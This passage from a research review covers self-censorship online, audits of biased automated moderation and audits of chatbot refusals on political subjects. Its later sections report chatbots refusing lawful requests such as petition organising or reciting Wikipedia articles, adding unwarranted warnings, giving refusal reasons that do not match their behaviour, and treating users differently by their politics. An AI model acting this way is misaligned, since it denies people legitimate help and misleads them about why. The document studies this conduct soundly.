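People's willingness to share minority views rose by about 0.21 points with each standard deviation increase in how diverse they considered the community. (Zhao and colleagues give 0.29, but that is the difference between the effects on minority and majority views.) Participants were also much more willing to support a minority view than to write one. They would upvote 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with, and 53.3% of those they weren't willing to post. Anonymous voting therefore lets some people who won't post influence which arguments others see.

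The researchers discarded 74 responses in which participants thought their own view should not be allowed in the subreddit. This helps isolate fear of disapproval, but it also excludes some people who might have stayed silent because they expected a moderator to delete their comment.

### Publishing an opinion under one's own name

Because hypothetical comments have no consequences, Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, asked 3,152 Americans to make a decision that seemed to have some. In 2021 and 2023, participants said how far they agreed that trans women should be allowed in women's sports competitions, or that many people are too sensitive about race. Most answered both questions. They then chose whether the researchers could post their answer, with their name, on a public Twitter page. Those who refused could reconsider in return for extra tickets in a $100 lottery,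 and some who agreed had to say how many tickets they would give up to publish.

Without extra tickets, only 24% agreed to publish under their names. About 40% of people with strongly liberal views agreed, and moderates were the least willing. Conservative views were more common in the sample, but the people who held them were less willing to publish, so the published opinions would have made the group look more liberal than it was. Women were about five percentage points less willing than men, which fits the Swiss study's finding that women were less comfortable.

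Some participants first read about people who had lost their jobs after a backlash against something they posted. This lowered willingness to publish by about two points, too little to distinguish from chance. Others learned how many people in an earlier group had been willing to publish, but not which opinions that group held. Participants who saw a high figure (60% or 67%, depending on the topic) were about five points more willing than those who saw a low one (13% or 7%). On this evidence, what others do matters more than a warning about penalties, as Penney's theory would predict. However, a short text about strangers is a mild threat.

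The effect was too small, on average, to sustain the chain reaction that Kuran's tipping points can produce. The high and low figures differed by 47 points on one topic and 60 on the other, so for every ten additional people who seemed willing to speak, about one more became willing. Ten new speakers would have to bring in at least ten others to keep a chain reaction going, so at this rate it would soon die out. A few groups may contain enough people with low tipping points to start a cascade, but the average participant was much less sensitive. In a follow-up with a third group that saw no figure, the high figure raised willingness by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

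Publicity changed what people said as well as whether they would publish it. In the 2021 experiment, participants who knew their answers might appear online gave slightly more liberal answers, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kuran would call this preference falsification. The shift disappeared among people who had read about the backlash, perhaps because the text annoyed them and made them less willing to conform.

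Morales and Samahita told participants that they would ask the recruitment company for their names, but they did not expect to publish any because the company had refused such requests before. Most participants seem to have taken the possibility of publication seriously, since only 13% thought it "extremely unlikely". The new Twitter page had few readers, though, so the decision carried less risk than posting to one's own friends and colleagues.

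### AI moderators and suspected bots

Most experiments on AI and human moderators have measured what people think of the moderators, not whether people hold back more when the moderator is an AI. In *When AI moderates online content*, an experiment with 676 people, users trusted AI as much as humans to moderate posts. *Perceptions of AI as a Misinformation Moderator* reports two experiments with 698 people in total. Participants rated an AI moderator as less effective than a human one at first, but not a year later. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) measured trust and perceived accountability on a simulated social media site over two days, attributing moderation to other users, an automated system or nobody in particular. In *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, Wiesner (2026) asked 572 Austrian internet users to evaluate different ways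 of moderating uncivil comments.

Trust in a moderator is a poor measure of willingness to post, because someone may trust it and have nothing to say, or distrust it and keep arguing. A German experiment on willingness to join AI-run deliberation comes closer to measuring willingness to post, but it concerns facilitators rather than moderators.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied behaviour instead, analysing 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and comparing how often users posted before and after a removal. They gave each user a self-censorship score between 0 and 1. A user whose posting did not change would score about 0.07, and one who posted 84% less would score 0.5. Self-censorship was lowest after a removal by a bot, higher after one by a moderator's personal account, and highest after one by an account representing the whole moderation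 team.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the impersonal team account drives people away, but bots are impersonal too, and they had the smallest effect. Another possible explanation is that teams, individuals and bots deal with different kinds of offence. Someone whose post had the wrong format would hear from a bot and stay, while someone accused of harassment would hear from the team and leave. Zhou and colleagues did find that reactions depended on the offence. They classed an account as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto", which would include simple programs that follow keyword rules, so their finding may not extend to a language model that judges what a comment means.

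Suspecting that other commenters are bots could also affect who speaks. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 619 people tried to tell human profiles from bots. Their party loyalties led to systematic mistakes, and they tried to avoid interacting with accounts they took for bots. If people mostly suspect their opponents, a hostile thread may intimidate them less, because they can dismiss part of it as fake. But they may also stop answering real people on the other side, who might then get fewer replies even though they broke no rules.

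### From stated willingness to actual posting

People probably overstate how likely they are to post. Participants in the subreddit survey said they were likely to post roughly half of their majority views, yet most members of large online communities rarely or never comment. The gap between majority and minority views is more believable than either figure if people exaggerate equally in both cases, but they may not. People may find it easier to imagine joining a friendly crowd than to do it, or someone who expects to keep quiet among opponents may lose their temper and reply.

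Predictions about a new rule are harder still. In Penney's survey, 39% of respondents expected to speak or write less under a vague law against cyberbullying. When Germany introduced a law requiring platforms to remove illegal content quickly, Maaß and colleagues compared more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages from before and after it took effect. According to a review by Festic and colleagues, the share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the German law put duties on platforms while Penney's hypothetical law threatened individuals. But the contrast is a reason not to treat the 39% as a forecast of lost comments.

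Comment counts have the opposite weakness. If a fifth of the less active half of Naver's commenters stopped writing, a tenth of all commenters would disappear, but the number of comments would fall by only about 3%, which a busy news week could hide. A survey could detect those people's reluctance to comment, but not whether they had stopped. To find that out, researchers would need to ask people about the views they keep to themselves and then, with their consent, track what the same people's accounts post.

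## Audits of automated moderation: whose posts are flagged

An audit tests a moderation system directly, while surveys record what people expect it to do to them. Researchers collect posts, decide which ones the rules permit, run them all through the software and compare its mistakes between groups of speakers. The most useful figure is the false-positive rate, the share of a group's permitted posts that the software flags. Counting flags isn't enough, because a group might be flagged more often either by mistake or because it breaks the rules more often.

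### How unequal errors add up

Suppose a forum receives 98,000 comments that follow its rules, and one group of users writes a tenth of them. The moderation software wrongly flags 2% of that group's permitted comments and 1% of everyone else's. That makes 196 wrong flags for the smaller group and 882 for the rest, or 1,078 in all. The smaller group writes 10% of the permitted comments but receives 18% of the wrong flags. The overall false-positive rate is 1.1%, so a platform that published only that figure would hide the difference between the groups.

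These rates matter for a regular commenter. If errors were independent, someone who posted 50 permitted comments a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 1% rate, and a 64% chance at the 2% rate. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because software tends to repeat a mistake on the same kind of wording, so a few people would receive many of the wrong flags.

Gaps of this size are also easy to miss. An auditor who tests 1,000 permitted comments from each group would expect to find 10 wrongly flagged in one group and 20 in the other, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce. Testing 5,000 comments from each group would make the gap clear.

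Auditors also need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic. The odds that a participant rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant was LGBTQ+, other things being equal. If half of non-LGBTQ+ participants called a comment toxic, about 62% of otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participants would. This disagreement also affects measured accuracy. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), conventional models reach 0.95 on a common measure, but at most 0.73 once researchers account for disagreement among the people who label the posts. The measure is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic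 post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An audit's results depend on whose judgement it uses as the standard. A system may match the average annotator and still mislabel posts from a community whose members read the same words differently.

### Dialect, and the end of Perspective

The best-known early audits concerned African American English. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington found that classifiers flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. In a second dataset, the figures were 26% and 5%. Fortune (2019) reported that human annotators had often marked ordinary phrases in the dialect as offensive. A neural network trained on their labels made the same association in new tweets. The researchers tested Perspective in the same way.

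According to the university's Allen School (2019), the annotators called 55% of tweets offensive when they saw only the text, but 44% when they also saw the writer's dialect and race. They found 33% personally offensive. Some of the software's bias therefore came from asking people to judge tweets without knowing who wrote them. Moderation software also usually processes posts without that information.

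The pattern extends beyond dialect. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which tweets from non-binary users were more likely to be misclassified as toxic. The less well represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services, including Perspective and systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, on seven datasets. The services were more likely to wrongly suppress posts related to identity than other posts. That audit sorted texts by the group they discussed, which is not always the writer's own, so a straight councillor writing about gay marriage could also be affected.

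Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models, which changes how they can correct bias. Fixing the 2019 classifiers meant collecting better labels and retraining. With a language model, a moderator can add a sentence to the policy saying that a dialect is not evidence of abuse, though the model may not apply it correctly.

The choice of supplier can also affect which posts are flagged. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication ran 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. They combined each group's name with the same set of statements, so differences in scores could be traced to the group or the system. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* reports that Mistral's two systems gave the highest hate speech scores, GPT-4o and Perspective gave more moderate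 ones, and OpenAI's moderation tool varied most in its judgements. The same comment could therefore be allowed on one forum and removed from another with the same written rules. But the sentences were artificial statements about groups, so the study doesn't show how often each system flags real comments by members of those groups.

### People who describe racism

Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, tested five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including what were then the most recent language models. They ran the algorithms on real posts in which users of a neighbourhood-based social media platform described being targets of racism. The algorithms disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic content to remove. Such posts may use the vocabulary of race and insult without insulting anyone, as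 when a neighbour writes that a shopkeeper followed her around because she is Black.

Negative tone alone does not explain why posts about racial discrimination are censored more. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), an earlier version of this work, compared them with accounts of other bad experiences that had nothing to do with race. Both software and people still censored the accounts of racial discrimination more.

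*Who Gets Flagged?* explains that platforms rely on both software and users to flag posts, which human moderators then review. Lee and colleagues found that users, too, disproportionately flagged disclosures of racism for removal. A platform that switched off its classifier and relied on user reports would therefore keep much of the problem. If it trained a new classifier on those reports, the new one would probably have the same bias.

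In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that seeing examples of this suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it. In the earlier thesis, third-party viewers also felt more alienated from the hosting platform. A wrongful removal can thus affect people other than the post's author, as Penney's survey also suggested. The experiment measured how people felt about the community, but not whether they posted less in it.

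Lee and colleagues also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence disclosures of racism. This suggests that some of the flagging came from how people understood the rules, and not only from hostility to the subject, since a few new sentences would probably not remove hostility. The change is also easy to adopt, because a platform already shows guidelines to people who report posts. The thesis had instead proposed an intervention to increase empathy, which would require more effort from the people flagging posts.

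Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained models to distinguish acts of racism from "recalls", in which people recount racism they have experienced. The models did this with high accuracy, even though acts and recalls share many linguistic features. Accuracy is usually lower on a live platform than on a researcher's dataset, because the mix of posts is different and constantly changing. General toxicity scores are not designed to make this distinction. They measure how much a post resembles abuse, and a faithful account of abuse closely resembles it.

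### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four general language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. The audit used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Each system had to classify the slur as derogatory or as reclaimed, meaning that it expressed pride or camaraderie. Where a system could only return a harm score or a flag, the researchers converted its output into one of the two labels.

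Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ the share expected from chance alone. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance and a negative value is worse. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that handed out labels at random in the same proportions would match the community 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.30 would mean matching it about 66% of the time.

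Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, for which every system except Llama 3 (0.04) had a negative kappa. Chance and Chang note that dominant groups widely use the b-word in its reclaimed sense, while reclaimed use of the n-word belongs to Black communities. Their data can't show why the gap exists, but it is consistent with the 2019 dialect findings, even though the technology has completely changed since then. Perspective ranked near the bottom, so reading a post in context seems to help somewhat.

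WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. OpenAI's moderation system often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero. A forum using it could remove a joke between friends and leave up an insult to a woman. How well a system did depended little on whether it was built for moderation.

Some of these results may overstate how often the systems would err on an ordinary forum. WildGuard is designed mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, and its "harmful request" flag fits a free-standing tweet poorly. Nearly half of the posts, 141 of the 300, came from DynaHate, a dataset of examples that people wrote to trick classifiers. The annotators were also asked to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but the definition of the models' task did not include that assumption. When the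 author is unknown, labeling a bare sentence derogatory may be reasonable. The models date from around 2024, so newer ones may do better, although platforms that check billions of posts have a strong reason to use small, cheap models.

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems by adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reclaimed posts a system recognised with how often it was right when it called a post reclaimed. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for two others, Llama 3 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, whose policies were not in the prompt, could not be steered at all.

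ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, was one of the four that improved. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general lowering of scores rather than better judgement. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model separated the two uses slightly better than before, but the change would also let more real abuse through.

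Adding definitions also changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Before the change, explanations of reclaimed posts mentioned features particular to each slur, such as affection and playfulness for the b-word. Afterwards, explanations for all three slurs used the same words from the instructions, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". A moderator reading these explanations might think the model had understood the policy when it had mostly repeated it. The guideline change that worked on people in the study by Lee and colleagues may therefore not work on models given the same text.

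### Arguing back against sexism

Political comment raises a similar problem whenever someone quotes an insult to condemn it. In April 2022, a British newspaper reported an allegation that Angela Rayner, a Labour politician, had tried to distract Boris Johnson in Parliament by crossing and uncrossing her legs. People explaining why the report was sexist probably had to mention her legs.

Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, tested five small open models on tweets about 38 female UK MPs, collected from the days around events such as the Rayner report and Priti Patel's resignation as home secretary. Annotators labelled the tweets sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and the models used the same three categories. The models frequently misclassified anti-sexist tweets as harmful, particularly during politically charged events, when attackers and defenders wrote in similar styles.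 Public attention is also highest during these events.

The exact error rates are hard to interpret because of how Dutta and Banducci settled disagreements between annotators. Three expert annotators labelled each of the last 510 tweets, and the researchers adopted the label with the fewest votes to avoid losing minority opinions. If two experts called a tweet anti-sexist and one called it neither, it counted as neither, and a model that agreed with the majority was marked wrong. The central finding is more reliable, because no tweet in that set received both a sexist and an anti-sexist label, so a model that called an anti-sexist tweet sexist contradicted all three experts. The tweets were also among the most liked and shared, so they may not resemble a typical reply that got little attention.

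Missed abuse can affect participation as much as wrongful flags do. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, much of it without any overtly hateful word. When they gave GPT-4 access to these examples and the members' explanations, its moderation feedback became more accurate about the context. An audit that counted only false positives would rate a system that never flagged anything as excellent, even though it would miss the comments that make minority users leave.

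### Which topics disappear

Most audits examine whose posts the software flags. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, examined what remains of the conversation after flagged posts are removed. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American Twitter users and simulated removing every tweet that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. At the common threshold of 0.8, this removed 3% of the tweets.

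To measure the change, they turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space. Tweets with similar meanings lie close together, even if they use different words. A measure called the Bhattacharyya distance then compares the cloud of tweets before and after removal:

*D* = ⅛(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) + ½ ln[det *Σ* / √(det *Σ*₁ · det *Σ*₂)].

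Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average positions before and after, *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ describe how the tweets spread out around them, and *Σ* is the average of the two spreads. The first part grows when the centre of the conversation moves and the second when its spread changes. (The 2024 version of the paper omits the logarithm, but without it two identical clouds would be half a unit apart.)

Deleting tweets at random left the distance at almost zero. Deleting the toxic 3% of tweets changed the conversation about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. Changes in the spread of the tweets accounted for 96% of the difference. Moderation mainly removed unusual tweets and left the average tweet much the same.

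Insults against political figures lost the largest share of tweets to the filter, but that share was only around a tenth, so the comparison with four topics does not mean that four topics vanished. Discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost more than most. Habibi and colleagues checked whether swear words accounted for the result by removing the part of each tweet's position that its toxicity score could predict. The distortion hardly changed, so it reflects the subjects that people discuss angrily and not just the angry words.

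If people swear more about police violence than about tax, a profanity filter that made no mistakes would still shift the conversation towards tax. Better accuracy would solve the problems of dialect and reclaimed slurs, but it wouldn't prevent this shift.

The measure reveals little about viewpoint, though. If a filter removed equal numbers of angry tweets from both sides of the abortion debate, the topic would shrink but the balance between them would not change. By design, the measure also takes no account of whether content is worth keeping, so the loss of racist abuse counts the same as the loss of an argument about racism. Twitter's own moderators had already removed some tweets before the researchers collected the rest, so the results describe stricter filtering on top of existing moderation. The simulation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response.

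Habibi and colleagues suggest rewriting toxic tweets instead of deleting them. They used GPT-4o mini to rephrase tweets with toxicity scores above 0.5. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, with less distortion than removal. The benefit was small for the most toxic tweets, which often contained only an insult. In one example, an obscenity aimed at more than 60 million voters became "I strongly disagree with you". The rewrite kept the topic, but the writer might not recognise the opinion as theirs. The researchers did not ask writers whether they would accept such changes.

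### Claims of political bias

People who accuse platforms of political bias may mean that moderators enforce the rules more harshly against their side, or that the rules themselves favour the other side. An audit can test enforcement, but it has to take the rules as given.

American conservatives who complain of biased moderation can cite Twitter's decision in October 2020, weeks before a presidential election, to block links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Twitter's chief executive later called this a mistake. Conservatives can also cite data on suspensions. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active during that election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later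 as accounts that had shared a pro-Biden one.

The main argument against reading this as bias is in the same study: the pro-Trump accounts also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

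Software that treats two camps identically can still flag one more often if that camp breaks the rules more often. Suppose each camp posts 10,000 comments, and 4% of the first camp's comments break the rules, compared with 1% of the second's. If the software catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted comments in both camps, it will flag 456 comments from the first camp and 189 from the second, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

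Mosleh and colleagues show that the gap could have arisen without bias, but they don't rule bias out. Sharing a poor news source is not in itself a violation, and unlike the dialect audits, the study did not compare false-positive rates. It also covers Twitter before Elon Musk bought the company and changed its moderation, so it is a poor guide to how X treats either side now. A better test would run posts through a moderation system that were identical except for the party they support. Fasching and Lelkes included ideological groups in their test sentences, but as targets of the statements rather than as speakers.

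Civil liberties groups make the opposite complaint. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* argues that enforcement falls hardest on marginalised groups, and that outsiders cannot check this because platforms control the information. It calls for laws requiring companies to publish more than totals of removed content.

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Conservative, transgender and Black users all reported more removals than other people did, but the kinds of posts removed differed. Conservatives reported losing posts that platforms had called offensive, false or hateful, including posts about Covid. Transgender users often reported losing posts about transgender and queer issues, or posts that followed the guidelines but that platforms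 had labelled as adult content. Black users often reported losing posts about racism and racial justice. The researchers concluded that removals of conservative content often enforced the rules as written, while removals affecting transgender and Black users more often involved permitted posts or grey areas.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they had posted, which may be too favorable. A conservative could also object that the comparison assumes the rules on Covid misinformation and hate speech were right. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what the rules should be. Appel and Pan (2023) found that even when Republicans agreed that content was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to say that platforms should remove it, and more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship. The study also found some evidence that Democrats would use moderation to help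 their party, but differences in values explained far more of the gap. More accurate software would not settle this dispute, because the two sides would still disagree about what it should remove.

The evidence of unequal errors is therefore stronger for dialect, reclaimed slurs and accounts of racism than for party politics. In the first three categories, researchers found that software flagged posts that broke no reasonable rule. For conservatives, the best data show differences in both penalties and behaviour, so it is unclear how many of the penalties were mistakes.

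### What happens after a flag

Most auditors can test only the moderation services that companies sell or publish. Facebook, Instagram and X don't say which models they use, though Fasching considers it highly likely that they use or are considering systems similar to those he tested. The effect of a flag also depends on what the platform does next, such as deleting the comment, showing it to fewer people or sending it to a human moderator who may quickly restore it.

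Audits also don't track what writers do after their posts are wrongly flagged. Someone whose account of racism is removed might appeal, reword it, post it elsewhere or never mention the subject again, and the audit would record one error in each case. In the forum with 100,000 comments, the 196 wrong flags on the smaller group would mean 196 lost comments if everyone kept posting as before. If 50 of the writers left, and each would otherwise have posted 20 more comments that year, the forum would lose about 1,200 comments in total.

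## Audits of chatbot refusals on political subjects

A chatbot can affect a comment before it reaches any moderation system. Suppose a tenant wants to speak against a demolition plan at a council meeting and asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a two-minute speech. The chatbot might decline, lecture her about respecting other views, or write a speech that leaves out her best argument. She might then write the speech herself, try another chatbot or stay at home. Researchers have studied how chatbots respond by sending them thousands of political requests and counting the refusals.

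### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Over-refusal can be a side effect of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes three stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in large collections of writing, which gives it knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. It then learns to follow instructions from examples of requests paired with good responses. In the third stage, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. If the people ranking the answers prefer a polite refusal to a risky answer, the chatbot learns to refuse. It also applies this training to new requests, so a model trained not to help plan a riot might refuse a request about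 a lawful march, since both mention crowds, police and a meeting point.

Developers also put filters around the model, which can block a request before it reaches the model or replace the answer afterwards. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use the form of a refusal to infer whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. An error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter. A refusal in fresh wording suggests the model's training, and it may appear on some attempts and not others because the model's output is partly random. Filters can be crude. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged biographical text about Joe Biden's family that described the car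 accident in which his first wife and daughter died.

Developers have an incentive to accept such mistakes, because failing to give a tenant her speech does the company little harm, while a harmful answer can bring a scandal or a fine. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, argue that a company will refuse more than it should if it faces larger penalties for allowing too much than for refusing too much. In China, rules from 2023 require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

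### Refusing and leaving things out

Noels and colleagues call an explicit refusal "hard censorship" and the selective omission of important facts "soft censorship", whether or not anyone intended it. A user who gets a refusal knows it and can look elsewhere, but may never find out about an omission. Refusals could therefore affect who speaks, while omissions are more likely to affect which arguments people make.

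To measure refusals and omissions, the researchers asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals. To find omissions, the researchers compared the models' replies with one another. For example, if at least 80% of the models mentioned that a politician had committed a certain crime, they counted a description of the politician that left it out as soft censorship.

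Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. The two Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese-born figures than about others. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left information out of its answers, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look open.

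The home-audience pattern is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because many of the other models didn't show it. The evidence on omissions is also thin. In English, the models reached the 80% threshold on a crime-related point for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models are Western, so the consensus largely reflects what Western models mention. Some refusals were also harmless, such as a reply that asked, in effect, which of two men called Michael Collins the user meant.

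### How refusals change over time

A one-off audit can go out of date within weeks, so Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to several models every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and asked each model to repeat them, because neutral, encyclopaedic text should rarely trigger a refusal. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On a set of topics that are heavily censored in China, DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

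The models' explanations fell into four categories:

- **Length:** GPT-4.1 declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs because it was too long, although it repeated longer articles on more than 380 occasions.
- **Content policy:** GPT-5 refused an article on ethnic stereotypes because it contained derogatory ones.
- **Unverified information:** GPT-5 refused the article "Tech bro", which has a section on political influence, because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people.
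- **Legal risk:** GPT-5 refused an article on the effects of the Harvey Weinstein scandal because the allegations in it might be defamatory.

Dai and colleagues don't assume that these explanations describe what really caused the refusals, since the models often repeated similar articles without complaint.

Refusals that cited length account for most of the difference between GPT-5's refusal rate and GPT-4.1's higher one. They made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models declined a little over 1% of the articles. GPT-5 was also the model most likely to offer a version with passages removed, and the researchers did not count a reply as a refusal if the model failed to repeat the text but did not say so. Part of GPT-5's improvement may therefore be a change in how it withholds text.

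Refusals on some subjects rose suddenly, without any announcement from OpenAI. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025. GPT-5's rate for abortion articles rose from zero to 20% in early September, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills. The timing may be a coincidence, and the abortion figure rests on only two articles. To check for chance, the researchers made 100 requests to GPT-4.1 for the article "Abortion". It refused explicitly 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It also refused 75 of 100 requests for an article on anti-abortion movements, which it had not refused before, so testing each article once can miss a refusal that most users would encounter.

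However, few people need a chatbot to recite Wikipedia before they comment on abortion. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked more ordinary questions, such as what a book is about or whether a 14-year-old should read it. In February 2026, they asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. These included 200 books that Americans had formally asked schools or libraries to restrict. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals.

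Replies about restricted books contained warnings more often, in 44.6% of cases compared with 33.3% for other books. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from refusing to warning, but some of those warnings may be accurate answers. The widest gap, 19 percentage points, came from a request to explain why a book had been challenged. The researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "explicit" and "mature content", so a reply that correctly reported parents' complaints about explicit scenes would have counted as a warning. Politics was the recorded reason for only a tenth of the challenges, although another 45% concerned race or LGBTQ+ themes, so the study is only partly about politics. On this evidence, a parent preparing to defend a novel at a school board meeting would almost certainly get an answer, though perhaps one with unwarranted warnings.

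### Asking for help to take part

Liu and colleagues tested requests much closer to participation, in which imaginary users wanted help with lawful, nonviolent political acts. These involved expressing an opinion (such as writing a statement about a government policy) or organising other people (such as running a petition campaign). Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. The researchers set each request in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English requests that four American and four Chinese models explicitly refused.

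| Developer's country | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Set in China | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0% | 0.3% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| China | 24.0% | 28.5% | 86.1% | 32.6% | 59.7% |

Almost all the requests that the American models refused came from people who wanted to organise in China. The published figures imply that these models refused about 44% of such requests, including roughly two thirds of those that opposed the government. The Chinese models were stricter everywhere. They refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of a government, so their refusals don't seem intended simply to protect the authorities from criticism.

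Misunderstanding doesn't explain the refusals either. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without mobilising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, three of the four never refused, and those three correctly labelled this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. A more capable model would not necessarily refuse less, because these models could already make the distinction but still refused many of the requests.

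The form of the refusal also depended on language. The Chinese models deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English. An audit limited to explicit refusals would have missed these answers.

### When the answer depends on who asks

Chatbots can also treat users differently according to the politics they reveal. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who differed only in their randomly assigned views. On abortion, the user described a position over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of those to everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time overall, but it refused conservatives more often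 than liberals, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral's estimated refusal rate was about 24 percentage points higher for the most conservative users than for the most liberal.

These refusals are a poor guide to whether people can get help. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the system gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides at length. A balanced explanation might be what someone needs before writing a comment, and a chatbot that gives no opinion may leave more room for the user's. The results do show that a test with one neutral user can miss differences between users.

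*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that Meta's Llama models treated users unequally when political questions came with a short biography of the person asking. Llama 4 Scout declined 13.5% of the questions when the biography suggested a conservative, compared with 3.1% in the comparison group. The Llama models' refusals were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine. No single group fares worse in every test, since Claude was more willing to give conservatives a position in Timoneda's test.

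### What developers measure, and why they refuse

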